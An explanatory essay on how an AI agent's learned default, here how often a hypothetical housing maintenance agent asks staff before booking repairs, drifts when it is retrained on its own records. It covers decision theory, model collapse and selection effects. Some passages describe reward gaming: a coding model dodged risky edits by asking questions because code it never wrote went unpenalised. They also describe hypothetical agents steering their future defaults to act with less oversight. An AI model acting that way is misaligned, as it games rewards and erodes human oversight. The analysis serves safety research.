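# How an AI agent's default behaviour drifts when it is retrained on its own past actions

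## The learned default and the loop that retrains it

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages and placing orders. Its default policy is what it does, or the probabilities with which it chooses, when it has no reason to do otherwise. Designers can write this default as a fixed rule, or they can have the agent learn it from a record of its own past actions and update it as the record grows. If the default is learned, each action adds to the evidence about what the agent normally does, and so helps determine what it does the next time it is unsure. Over many rounds, the default can change without the agent or its designers intending it, and this change is called default drift.

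A hypothetical housing company runs an agent that handles tenants' maintenance requests. For each request, the agent can ask a member of staff first, or it can proceed alone and book the repair. By default, it asks in 97% of cases and proceeds alone in 3%, so 1,000 requests lead to about 970 questions and 30 bookings that no person saw beforehand.

Real agents do stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By Claude's own classification, 35% of the stops Claude Code made on its own were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These are shares of stops, so they don't show how often the agent asked per task. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so the habit of asking comes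 partly from training, and more training can change it.

### When an agent may leave its default

The agents discussed here depart from their default only if every plausible model ranks the alternative above it. This unanimity rule comes from economics. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which had circulated since 1986, Bewley (2002) set out to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't.

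Standard decision theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Together with some other axioms, this yields a single probability distribution that the person uses to evaluate every gamble. Bewley dropped completeness and kept most of the other axioms, which yields a set of distributions, Π, instead. His first theorem is that the person prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher expected value under every distribution in Π, or E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π. If x has the higher expected value under some distributions and y under others, the two are incomparable. If Π has only one member, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

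Suppose a tenant reports a dripping radiator. If the request is what it seems, booking a plumber without asking saves the staff 10 minutes. If it isn't (the heating is due for replacement next week, say), the mistake costs them 200. Write p for the probability of a mistake. Proceeding alone then gains 10(1 − p) − 200p minutes over asking, or 10 − 210p, which is positive only when p is below about 4.8%. Now let the agent's plausible models put p anywhere between 1% and 8%. The most favourable model shows a gain of 7.9 minutes and the least favourable a loss of 6.8, so the options are incomparable and the agent keeps to its default. If better information narrows the range to between 1% and 4%, even the least favourable model shows a gain of 1.6 minutes. The rule then permits proceeding as an exceptional action, one that departs from the current default. (Since the default already proceeds alone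 3% of the time, the gain over the default is 97% of each figure, with the same sign.)

Bewley notes that the preference ordering alone would leave choices among incomparable options arbitrary. He therefore adds an inertia assumption that a person stays with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. He acknowledges that rationality allows inertia but doesn't require it, since choosing something incomparable to the status quo would be equally rational. Inertia does prevent a person from swapping haphazardly among incomparable options, which can lead them back to where they started and lose them a little money each time.

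The effect of the status quo is clearest in comparison with a rival theory that Bewley discusses, due to Gilboa and Schmeidler. Their decision maker scores each option by its lowest expected value over the set and chooses the option with the highest score. With p between 1% and 8%, proceeding scores −6.8 and asking scores 0, so an agent using that rule asks, whatever its default. An agent using the unanimity rule asks because asking is its default. If its default were to proceed, it would proceed under the same models and payoffs, and this dependence becomes important once a default has moved.

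Bewley gives three accounts of where the status quo comes from. In the first, a person is following a plan when an option appears to which they had assigned probability zero. The status quo is the planned behaviour, and if the person accepts the new option, it becomes the next status quo. In the second, the person foresees that new options will arrive, and the status quo is not using them. In this case, a choice need not become the new status quo. In the third and loosest account, nobody can plan a whole life, so people follow approximate plans, which may be rules of thumb or standardised procedures, and abandon them only when that seems necessary for an improvement.

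This last account is the nearest to an AI agent with a learned routine. But the theory barely constrains the plan, since it allows any plan that no other beats under every distribution, and there may be many of those. For possible experiments, Bewley suggests taking people's initial positions as given. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, works in the opposite direction. He starts from a bias towards the status quo, derives the set of distributions, and arrives at much the same rule: the agent leaves its "default option" only for something better under all of them. He too takes the status quo as given, with a separate preference ordering for each one the agent might hold. The rule therefore favours whatever the status quo happens to be, which for an agent with a learned default is a summary of its past behaviour.

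### Why learn a default, and what form it takes

Obvious defaults that a designer could write down include doing nothing and handing every decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists, among other reference points, a proposal by Kosoy to measure an agent against one that always delegates to the human.

Doing nothing is a workable default for a cleaning robot, but not for a car on a highway, where it would probably cause a crash. This example comes from *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). Experts can write a safe policy for such cases, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives a similar example on a winding road. "Follow the road" would be a better default there, but it is hard to define such a default in a way that carries over to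 other tasks. The housing company has the same problem. An agent that does nothing lets a burst pipe run, and one that always asks doesn't save anyone much work. The company would like the agent to do roughly what a sensible colleague does, but it has no written rule for this, only a file of past cases.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) have the same motive in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. They point out that in medicine or dialogue systems, one can often see what people observed and did, but not the policy behind those actions. They therefore estimate the policy by counting. If situation x occurs N(x) times in the record, and somebody took action a on N(x, a) of those occasions, the estimated default takes a with probability N(x, a)/N(x). For example, if the agent asked a question in 970 of 1,000 recorded requests, its estimated default is to ask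 97% of the time. For a situation with no entries, the estimate spreads the probability evenly over the available actions, so an agent that can only ask or proceed would ask only half the time, although these are the cases in which one would most like it to ask.

Imitated frequencies like these are the simplest form of learned default. The usual version for neural networks is behavioural cloning. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) defines it as supervised learning from states to actions, where training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. If the model could set a separate probability for every state, this average would be lowest when the probabilities exactly matched the recorded frequencies. A network also generalises from similar states, which can help or hurt.

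*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), which Simão and colleagues build on, comes close to the unanimity rule. Its agent copies the default's probability for any action that the record rarely shows in a given situation, and searches for improvements only among the other actions. The underlying requirement is that the new policy perform at least as well as the default, less a small tolerance, in every model of the environment that is plausible given the data. Bewley's condition has the same structure but allows no tolerance and requires strict improvement. Estimating the default from N recorded runs weakens the guarantee by a term that shrinks as 1/√N. However, the default is estimated and the policy improved only once, from data that another policy produced, and the improved policy's actions are not used to update the estimate.

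A learned default can also be a reference policy, with a training objective that penalises departures from it. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is defined as KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)), summed over actions, where π is the policy in training and β is the reference. If the reference asks 97% of the time, a policy that asks 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.05 (in natural logarithms), and one that asks half the time has a divergence of about 1.08. The penalty discourages the new policy from departing from the default, but enough reward will outweigh it.

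Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined what happens when the reference is itself an imitation of a trustworthy person. For example, a caretaker might never shut off a building's water without asking. An imitator with limited data can't rule that act out, so it gives it a small probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the caretaker is infinite. They worry more that a capable agent will find unfamiliar situations in which the imitator, uncertain what the caretaker would do, gives some probability to high-reward behaviour that the caretaker would never have shown. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but say they lack the tools to test this in practice.

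The remaining form is stored experience, which is common in agents built on language models. The agent keeps past cases, or lessons drawn from them, and consults them before acting. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the agent distils each episode into short notes and retrieves them when they are relevant to a later one, sometimes with only one bit of feedback, for success or failure. The default in such a system is whatever the model tends to do when given those notes, not a written rule such as "ask 97% of the time".

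These forms differ in whether they change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Behavioural cloning of a neural network changes them, as does training against a reference policy, though the reference itself is often a frozen copy. A table of counts involves no neural network, and consulting stored notes leaves the weights unchanged. For agent memory, the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes explicit experience, kept as text or skills that people can read and edit, from implicit experience, which is stored in the parameters. It also describes hybrid systems that accumulate explicit experience and periodically convert it into implicit experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) similarly separates an agent's model from its context, which includes its instructions and memory. The difference matters for repair because deleting a bad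 note is easier than removing a single habit from the weights.

### The retraining loop

The retraining loop is the cycle of acting, recording, fitting a new default to the record, and acting again. For the maintenance agent, one round t goes like this:

1. The agent starts with a default that asks in a share pₜ of cases. It also takes exceptional actions where its models agree. Counting both, it asks in a share qₜ of the requests that actually reach it.
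2. Staff and tenants respond. They approve, correct, complain, or stop bothering to reply.
3. The system stores some of these cases and may later filter or reweight them. In what remains, the asking share is rₜ.
4. The developers, or an automatic job that they set up, fit a new default to the record. Its asking share is pₜ₊₁.
5. They test the new version and deploy it, and it produces the next round's cases.

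If qₜ equals pₜ, rₜ equals qₜ and pₜ₊₁ equals rₜ, the default does not change. If any of these pairs differ, the default moves, unless another difference cancels the first. A policy that is unchanged after a full round is a stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same notion for predictive models whose predictions influence the data on which developers later retrain them. Such a model is stable if retraining on the data it induces produces the same model.

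Production systems already run loops of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their interactions with it, turns the users' responses into reward signals, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a suite of tests and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, and is kept short so that the training data stay close to what the current version would produce. This also means that a habit can pass through several rounds of training in a day. Composer learns from rewards, whereas the maintenance agent imitates its record, but in both cases the deployed version generates the data that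 shape its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) uses the term "data feedback" for any setting in which a model's past outputs influence its future training data.

The loop can run through stored cases, without training in the strict sense. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves an old execution as a demonstration, which influences what it does now, and the system stores the new execution for later retrieval. An error in the old execution can carry over into the new one and be stored with it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between errors that propagate and errors that reproduce in memories that hold general lessons. An error propagates when it affects later behaviour. It reproduces, and closes the loop, only when that behaviour leads the agent to record the error again as a new lesson.

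### Drift, steering and learning

In the running example, drift appears as a change in the asking share, pₜ − p₀, where p₀ is 97%. A fall to 94% doubles the number of bookings that no person saw beforehand, from 30 to 60 per thousand requests. Two other things can produce the same change in the figures without being drift.

One is warranted learning. Suppose the company replaces all its old boilers, so that far fewer requests hide an expensive problem. The agent ought to ask less often, and a default that stayed at 97% would be a fault. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, makes the general case: an agent that can't be optimal from the start, and that receives a reward signal in use, loses performance indefinitely if its developers largely ignore the signal. A learned default can move for good reasons even in a world that stands still, because the agent has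 become more skilled. In *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), simulated vehicles draw "default actions" from their own stored experience, and over 100,000 training episodes the defaults of two of them shifted leftward as they learned to steer round obstacles. (The defaults there serve to work out how much each vehicle contributed, and are not a fallback under uncertainty.)

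A change in the agent's default counts as learning, rather than drift, when it comes from new evidence in the record about which action is better. If requests, costs and risks stay the same and the record only gains more examples of the agent's usual behaviour, the agent can't learn from it whether asking is worthwhile. In principle, one could isolate drift by running the loop in a simulation where the world stays fixed and observing how the default still changes. In a live system, each update combines drift and learning, and the company sees only their total effect.

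The other behaviour that resembles drift is steering, where an agent chooses an action partly because of how it will change the agent's own future default. An agent that booked repairs on its own today in order to be freer tomorrow would be steering. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates the distinction with a person standing on a short path. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river to get by. The modified agent still responds to where the person is but never moves them as a means to its end, so it takes the long way round. By analogy, an agent whose default drifts responds to its current default and affects the next one, but it would choose the same actions even if they had no effect on the next one.

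This depends on the training set-up as much as on the agent, and it can change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines learners that alter the data they later receive, such as a recommender system that changes who its users are. An incentive to cause such a shift is called hidden while the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and a change to the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it. Changing the regime might therefore turn a loop that produces only drift into one that produces steering.

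Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The designers had wanted it to ask questions when requests were ambiguous, not when they were difficult. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. They describe the behaviour in terms of intention, but any intention concerned the reward on the task at hand, and nothing in their account suggests that the model was trying to shape later versions of itself. The behaviour therefore counts as drift, in this case towards asking more, although the more natural worry is that a model will drift towards asking less.

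Five mechanisms can cause drift in a loop like the maintenance agent's. The first is chance, because a finite record will rarely show exactly 97% and the next default copies the accidental difference. The second is selection, which moves the default when some actions are more likely than others to enter the record or stay in it. Third, if developers replace the reference policy with the policy they have just trained, or train the two jointly, the penalty on departures is then measured from a different policy. Fourth, staff and tenants adapt to the agent, and what they then send, approve or let pass becomes training data for the next default. Fifth, if a record lists an exceptional action without the reasons that justified it, the next default includes the exception as ordinary behaviour.

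## Chance: what happens when an agent imitates a finite record of itself

Suppose first that the record is unlimited. The maintenance agent asks in 97% of cases and proceeds alone in the other 3%, it takes no exceptional actions, and the system stores everything it does. Behavioural cloning fits best when it matches the recorded frequencies, so retraining leaves this default policy unchanged.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a more general version for language models. Each new training set contains a share λ of the current model's output and a share 1 − λ of fresh data from a fixed outside source. With unlimited data, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from that source by λ. If λ is 1, there is no outside data and "the population model does not move".

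Retraining then preserves every policy, including the bad ones. If a faulty update leaves the agent asking in only 90% of cases, the next record will contain questions in 90% of cases, and the agent trained on it will keep asking at that rate rather than return to its earlier one.

The result holds only if the agent draws its actions from its own probabilities. Many language models run at a lower "temperature", a setting that makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less so. At a temperature of 0.3, an agent with a 3% probability of proceeding alone would do so in about 0.001% of cases. Retraining on that record would remove the habit in one round, because of the temperature setting rather than chance. The calculations below assume that the agent samples from its unaltered probabilities, so any drift comes from the size of the record.

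### When each round replaces the record

Suppose each round replaces the record with n new actions, and the share of unapproved bookings among them becomes the next default. If the current share is p, the new share has expected value p and variance p(1 − p)/n. With p = 3% and n = 100, the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points. So the agent may well book without approval once in 100 requests, or five times, which would make the next default 1% or 5%.

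The following round starts from that new value, so the errors add up. Write pₜ for the share after t rounds. Each refit multiplies the expected value of pₜ(1 − pₜ) by 1 − 1/n, while the expected value of pₜ itself stays at p. It follows that the variance after t rounds is

p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ].

For n = 100, this gives a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points after 10 rounds and 13.6 after 100. The runs don't spread evenly around 3%, because the share can't fall below zero. Most slide towards few bookings or none, and a small number climb far above 3%.

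If 100 requests happen to include no unapproved booking, the new default gives that action a probability of zero, and imitation alone can't bring it back. The chance of this happening in the first refit is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. The default can also get stuck at 100%, because an agent that has booked without approval in all 100 cases has no record of asking to imitate. Every run eventually reaches one of these two ends. Since the average over all runs remains 3%, and each finished run contributes either 0 or 1 to it, 3% of runs must end with an agent that never asks. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, state the general rule for any number of options: only one option remains at the end, and each option's chance of being that one is its original share.

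In 97% of runs, the housing company ends up with an agent that always asks, which wastes staff time but is otherwise fairly harmless. Losing the rare action would be worse if that action were the safeguard. An agent that calls the gas emergency line in 3% of cases is likely to lose that habit in the same way. Rare situations also have small records. A company that logs 1,000 requests per round may have only 10 reports of a gas smell, so n is 10 for those reports, except to the extent that the network generalises from similar requests.

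### Genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century. In the Wright–Fisher model, a gene has several variants, the population has a fixed size, and each generation is a random sample of the one before. No variant has an advantage and none mutates, yet their shares change at random until only one variant is left. *Structural Drift* (2010) applies the model to chains of learners. It describes the process as a random walk over the biases of a coin, where tosses of the current coin determine the bias of the next. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that refitting a table of frequencies to a finite sample is exactly the same process. The training sample is the population, and the recorded examples are its individuals.

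The comparison supplies results on timing. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula, e^(−2np/τ), for the probability that an option with initial share p has vanished by round τ, where n is the number of requests per round. With 1,000 requests per round, an action that starts at 3% has an even chance of having vanished by about round 87. With ten times as many requests, reaching that even chance would take ten times as many rounds. The formula treats rounds as continuous time, and it fails for small records over few rounds. With n = 100, it gives the same action a 0.25% chance of vanishing at the first refit, but the true figure is 4.8%. If a company retrained every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding model, 87 rounds would take 18 days, although Cursor's model learns from rewards and from far more data per round.

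Benati and colleagues also tested the formula on a small neural network. They trained it to predict the moves of an artificial system with 30 states, then repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own predictions until the long-run probability of some state reached zero. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, this took about 310 retrainings on average, and the spread of the times closely matched the formula, which had no adjustable parameters. This is good evidence that sampling alone can account for the loss of a state in a simple network. Benati and colleagues leave language models to future work.

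Other networks depart from the formula. In Gilestro's experiments, two kinds of sequence model gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image model favoured its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Trained only on its own images, it went from thirty distinct types to one within fifteen generations. The paper is a preprint, and AI models ran the experiments and wrote the first draft under Gilestro's direction, so these measurements deserve more caution than the formulas, which anyone can check.

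### Model collapse

Researchers call the wider phenomenon model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on the output of earlier ones. In the experiment that made it famous, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, fell from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue every passage in the collection, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the cycle for several generations.

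Perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points when none of the original text was kept, but only slightly when a random 10% of it was mixed into every generation. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues name finite samples as the primary cause, alongside limits on what a network can represent and on how training fits it. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three. They also generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so the training data favoured likely text. The later models did produce more text that the original model would have rated as probable, but this is expected from beam search as well as from drift.

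In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked whether the decline depends on discarding the old data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of the same size, and a freshly initialised successor learned either from that set alone or from that set and all the earlier ones. They measured each model's error in predicting real stories from the original collection.

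For the smallest model, this error was 1.82 at the start. With replacement, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it was 1.74 at the fourth, slightly lower than at the start. The larger models showed the same pattern. Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps, so the team ran a control that discarded the old data but generated enough new data to match the accumulated amount. The error then reached 2.18, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the amount of data and the rest from keeping the older data. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 made replacement much worse, with an error of 9.85 by the tenth model, but did almost no harm when the data accumulated.

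These results are about predicting text, where there are a huge number of possible outputs, many of them rare. A choice between asking and proceeding has two options and perhaps thousands of recorded examples, so it should drift much more slowly than rare phrases disappear.

### Why keeping old records limits the drift

The protection that accumulation offers against chance follows from a short calculation. Let the first record contain n actions, so that the first default misses the true share by a random error ε₁ with variance p(1 − p)/n. The agent then produces n more actions, whose average differs from the current default by a fresh error ε₂. Pooled with the old records, they make up half the data, so the default moves by only ε₂/2. The third batch makes up a third of the data and moves it by ε₃/3, and so on. After t batches, the default is

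p + ε₁ + ε₂/2 + ε₃/3 + … + εₜ/t.

Each error has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n, and dividing an error by i divides its variance by i². The total variance is therefore about p(1 − p)/n times the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With p = 3% and n = 100, the standard deviation stays below about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the first record alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear regression. The error never exceeds π²/6 times its initial size if the data accumulate, but grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the previous round's.

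About 61% of the variance under this ceiling comes from the first batch, so an accident in the early records permanently affects the default, while later accidents have little effect. Once the pool contains an example of the rare action, that action can't disappear, though its share can shrink.

Many systems can't train on everything they have stored. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common compromise of keeping all the data but training each model on a random subset of fixed size. For the maintenance agent, with subsets of 100, the drift would still be limited to a standard deviation of about 3 points. The most important condition is that old records remain eligible for selection, even if each round uses only a few of them.

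### What outside records add, and what accumulation costs

Accumulation limits how far the default can drift by chance, but it does not reverse the drift. Reversing it requires records from outside the loop, such as records of requests that experienced caretakers handled without the agent.

Suppose caretakers ask in 97% of cases, and a faulty update has left the agent asking in 90%. The company replaces the record every round, and caretakers' cases make up 10% of each new record. By Hardt's Proposition 14, the error after t rounds is 0.9ᵗ times its original size, so it halves in about 7 rounds, from 7 percentage points to a little over 3. The error still disappears eventually if the caretakers' share shrinks from round to round, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit.

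In Proposition 15, the pool accumulates, and each round multiplies the error by 1 minus the fraction of the whole pool made up of new outside records. This fraction shrinks as the pool grows. If every round adds 10 caretakers' cases and 90 of the agent's own, the error shrinks only as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, as Hardt remarks after the proposition. Halving the error takes a 2¹⁰-fold increase in the number of rounds, so the error remaining at round 10 does not halve until about round 10,000. If the initial pool holds 100 cases that reflect the faulty default, the 7-point error is still 5.9 points after 7 rounds and takes about 1,500 rounds to fall to half its original size.

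The averaging that dilutes an unlucky batch also dilutes corrections and warranted learning. If the company replaces its boilers and the agent needs to ask less often, years of old cases will outweigh the new ones.

A growing deployment makes this worse. Suppose the outside records stay at 10 per round while the agent's own output starts at 90 and doubles every round. The fractions of outside records then have a finite sum, so by Proposition 15 the error never disappears, and about 90% of it remains however long the loop runs.

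Hardt's results describe unlimited data, so they leave out sampling noise. Gilestro calculates how much variety survives when both the agent's records and the outside records are finite. He finds that it depends almost entirely on how many outside records arrive per round, and hardly at all on their share of the total. Converted to the running example, 10 cases from caretakers keep the standard deviation of the default at 3.8 points in a record of 100 and at 3.7 points in a record of 1,000.

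This is consistent with Proposition 14, where only the share of outside cases matters, because that result concerns how fast an error shrinks, while this one concerns the long-run spread. With 10 outside cases in 1,000, an existing error takes 69 rounds to halve instead of 7. But the larger record also adds less noise per round, by about the same factor, so the long-run spread is nearly equal. A company should look at the share if it wants fast correction, and at the count if it cares how far the default wanders over the long term.

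The table compares the arrangements for a default that starts at 3% unapproved bookings, assuming the outside source also has 3%. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the formulas above.

| What happens to the record each round | After 1 round | After 10 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new actions replace it | 1.7 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| New actions replace it, 100 more each time | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
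| 90 new actions and 10 outside cases replace it | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| It keeps everything and gains 100 new actions | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The second row corresponds to the control experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Its variance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so no company will ever run enough rounds to get near the long-run figure of 17 points.

Outside records protect only the actions they contain. An action that occurs in one outside case in 10,000 will be missing from most batches of 1,000, and even a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it. The topic of the records also matters. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items in ten topics and tested two ways of distributing the same amount of outside data. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the data covered that topic, compared with 7% when the data was spread evenly. For the housing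 company, a hundred cases from caretakers about dripping taps would do little to preserve the right response to a smell of gas.

### Does accumulation prevent collapse or delay it?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that accumulating data avoids model collapse. A year earlier, Alemohammad and colleagues had studied image generators and concluded that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that one of the graphs in that earlier study, for a run in which the data accumulated, shows the error levelling off at a fairly low value.

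Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without bound. Alemohammad and colleagues were concerned with models that move away from the real data, whether or not the distance has a limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as its training set grows. A model could stop improving in this way while its error stays bounded, so the proof doesn't contradict the π²/6 ceiling.

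The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) makes the most pessimistic claim, that recovery from collapse is "nearly impossible". This is true for an agent that has lost an action and is retrained only on its own output. The claim seems too strong in general, because in Hardt's model a steady share of outside data removes any error, as long as the data cover every relevant situation.

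Others doubt that the severe cases matter much in practice. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, a 2026 paper on languages with little training data, follows Schaeffer and colleagues in calling catastrophic failure "often an artefact" of experiments that discard all the old data. It still predicts subtler distortions, particularly for groups whose data are already scarce. Shi and colleagues report a similar view, that variance usually takes so many rounds to vanish that its loss is not a practical concern. But they also found that image models trained on their own output soon began to copy their training images instead of producing new ones, so other losses can be fast even when variance falls slowly.

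There is also a substantive disagreement, which matters more for a learned default. The π²/6 ceiling assumes that each round's error is random and averages zero. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the error kept rising, though much more slowly than when new pictures replaced old ones, and details such as glasses became rarer. They also cite work by Martínez and colleagues in which image quality fell quickly despite accumulation, apparently only when each round added twice as much data as the pool already held. Sampling noise is a poor explanation for that case, because it shrinks as the pool triples each round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) identifies another way that error can exceed the ceiling, in procedures that first choose which variables to keep and then fit a model to them. If the first step drops a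 variable that matters, the bound on the second step doesn't limit the resulting loss.

Errors add up when they all go in the same direction. Suppose the share of questions in each new batch of records is one percentage point lower than in the default that produced it, perhaps because the agent runs at a low temperature and asking is the rarer action in some type of request. If each batch replaces the last, the default rate of asking falls by 10 points in 10 rounds. If each batch is added to the earlier ones, the rate falls by 1/2 a point, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, for a total of 2 points after 10 rounds, 4.2 after 100 and 6.5 after 1,000. This sum has no upper limit, so accumulating records slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

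## Selection: which actions reach the training record

One common source of errors that all go the same way is selection in what the record keeps.

Suppose the housing company trains only on requests that the agent closed within a day, to keep unfinished cases out of the data. The agent meets that deadline 90% of the time when it books a repair without approval, but 75% of the time when it asks first, since staff sometimes answer the next morning. If it asks first on 970 of 1,000 requests and books without approval on the other 30, the record will include about 728 of the requests where it asked and 27 of those where it didn't. Unapproved bookings make up 3% of all the requests but 3.6% of the record, so an agent that imitates the record will book without approval 3.6% of the time.

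### The odds rule

The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so the agent starts with odds of 3/97 for proceeding alone, or about 0.031. If the system keeps a fraction k₁ of the bookings and k₂ of the questions, the two appear in the record in the proportion pₜk₁ to (1 − pₜ)k₂, where pₜ is the current share of bookings. An agent fitted to that record has the odds

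pₜ₊₁/(1 − pₜ₊₁) = r × pₜ/(1 − pₜ), with r = k₁/k₂.

Each retraining on a fresh record multiplies the odds of proceeding alone by r, so t retrainings multiply them by rᵗ. Here r is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. The agent proceeds alone in 49.7% of cases after 19 rounds and in more than half, 54.2%, after 20. The drift depends only on the ratio, so a system that kept 9% of bookings and 7.5% of questions would drift just as fast with a much smaller record.

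| Ratio r | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 26.2% |
| 1.2 | 7.1% | 16.1% | 54.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 49.7% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rule about closing times favours unapproved bookings, even though it includes no condition about asking and nobody at the company has to prefer an agent that books alone. It would have the same effect if unapproved bookings were a bad idea. If 8% of them were mistakes, each unapproved booking would lose 6.8 minutes on average by the earlier figures, but the mistakes might only be discovered weeks after the filter had run. Removing near-duplicates could also favour unapproved bookings, if the agent's questions resemble one another more than its bookings do.

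The change is also hard to detect early. The first retraining moves the share by 0.6 percentage points, and chance alone moves it by about 0.5 points in a record of 1,000 actions. Someone comparing two successive versions would probably attribute the difference to noise.

Keeping earlier batches in the training data greatly slows the effect of selection. If each filtered batch is added to a pool that began with one batch of the same size, containing 3% bookings, the share of bookings reaches about 4.9% after 20 rounds instead of 54.2%. When independent filters act on the same record, their ratios multiply. A second filter that kept bookings 0.8 times as often as questions would bring the combined ratio to 0.96, and the default would drift slowly towards asking.

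### Generate, filter, fine-tune

Some training methods deliberately select which outputs to train on. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter language model questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers and fine-tuned the original model on it. The fine-tuned model then generated the next training set. On a test of commonsense questions, the method reached 72.5% accuracy, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

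STaR draws on expert iteration, a loop in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert" and then takes the expert's place. In STaR, the expert is a fixed check against the answer key. Since a wrong answer leaves nothing to imitate, the loop eventually stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues partly fixed this by showing the model the correct answer, letting it write reasoning to match, and storing that reasoning without the hint. The training record then looks as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.

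This filter works well for arithmetic because there is an answer key. The maintenance agent has none, so its developers would have to filter on something that tends to accompany good decisions, such as a closed ticket or an absence of complaints. Filtering can have side effects even with an answer key. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR's approach as often damaging calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, which an agent depends on if it asks when it is unsure.

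*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model is retrained on outputs that people have selected. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favourite, and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets on which developers may train later models. In the mathematical version, the model produces K outputs and a user picks one, with probability proportional to e^reward, where the reward is a number for how much people like that output. When K is very large, retraining multiplies each output's probability by e^reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

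This is the odds rule for any number of options, with r equal to e raised to the difference in reward. The effect is weaker when K is small. For example, a preference that would multiply the odds of a rare action by 1.2 when users choose from a large set multiplies them by only about 1.09 when users choose between two options.

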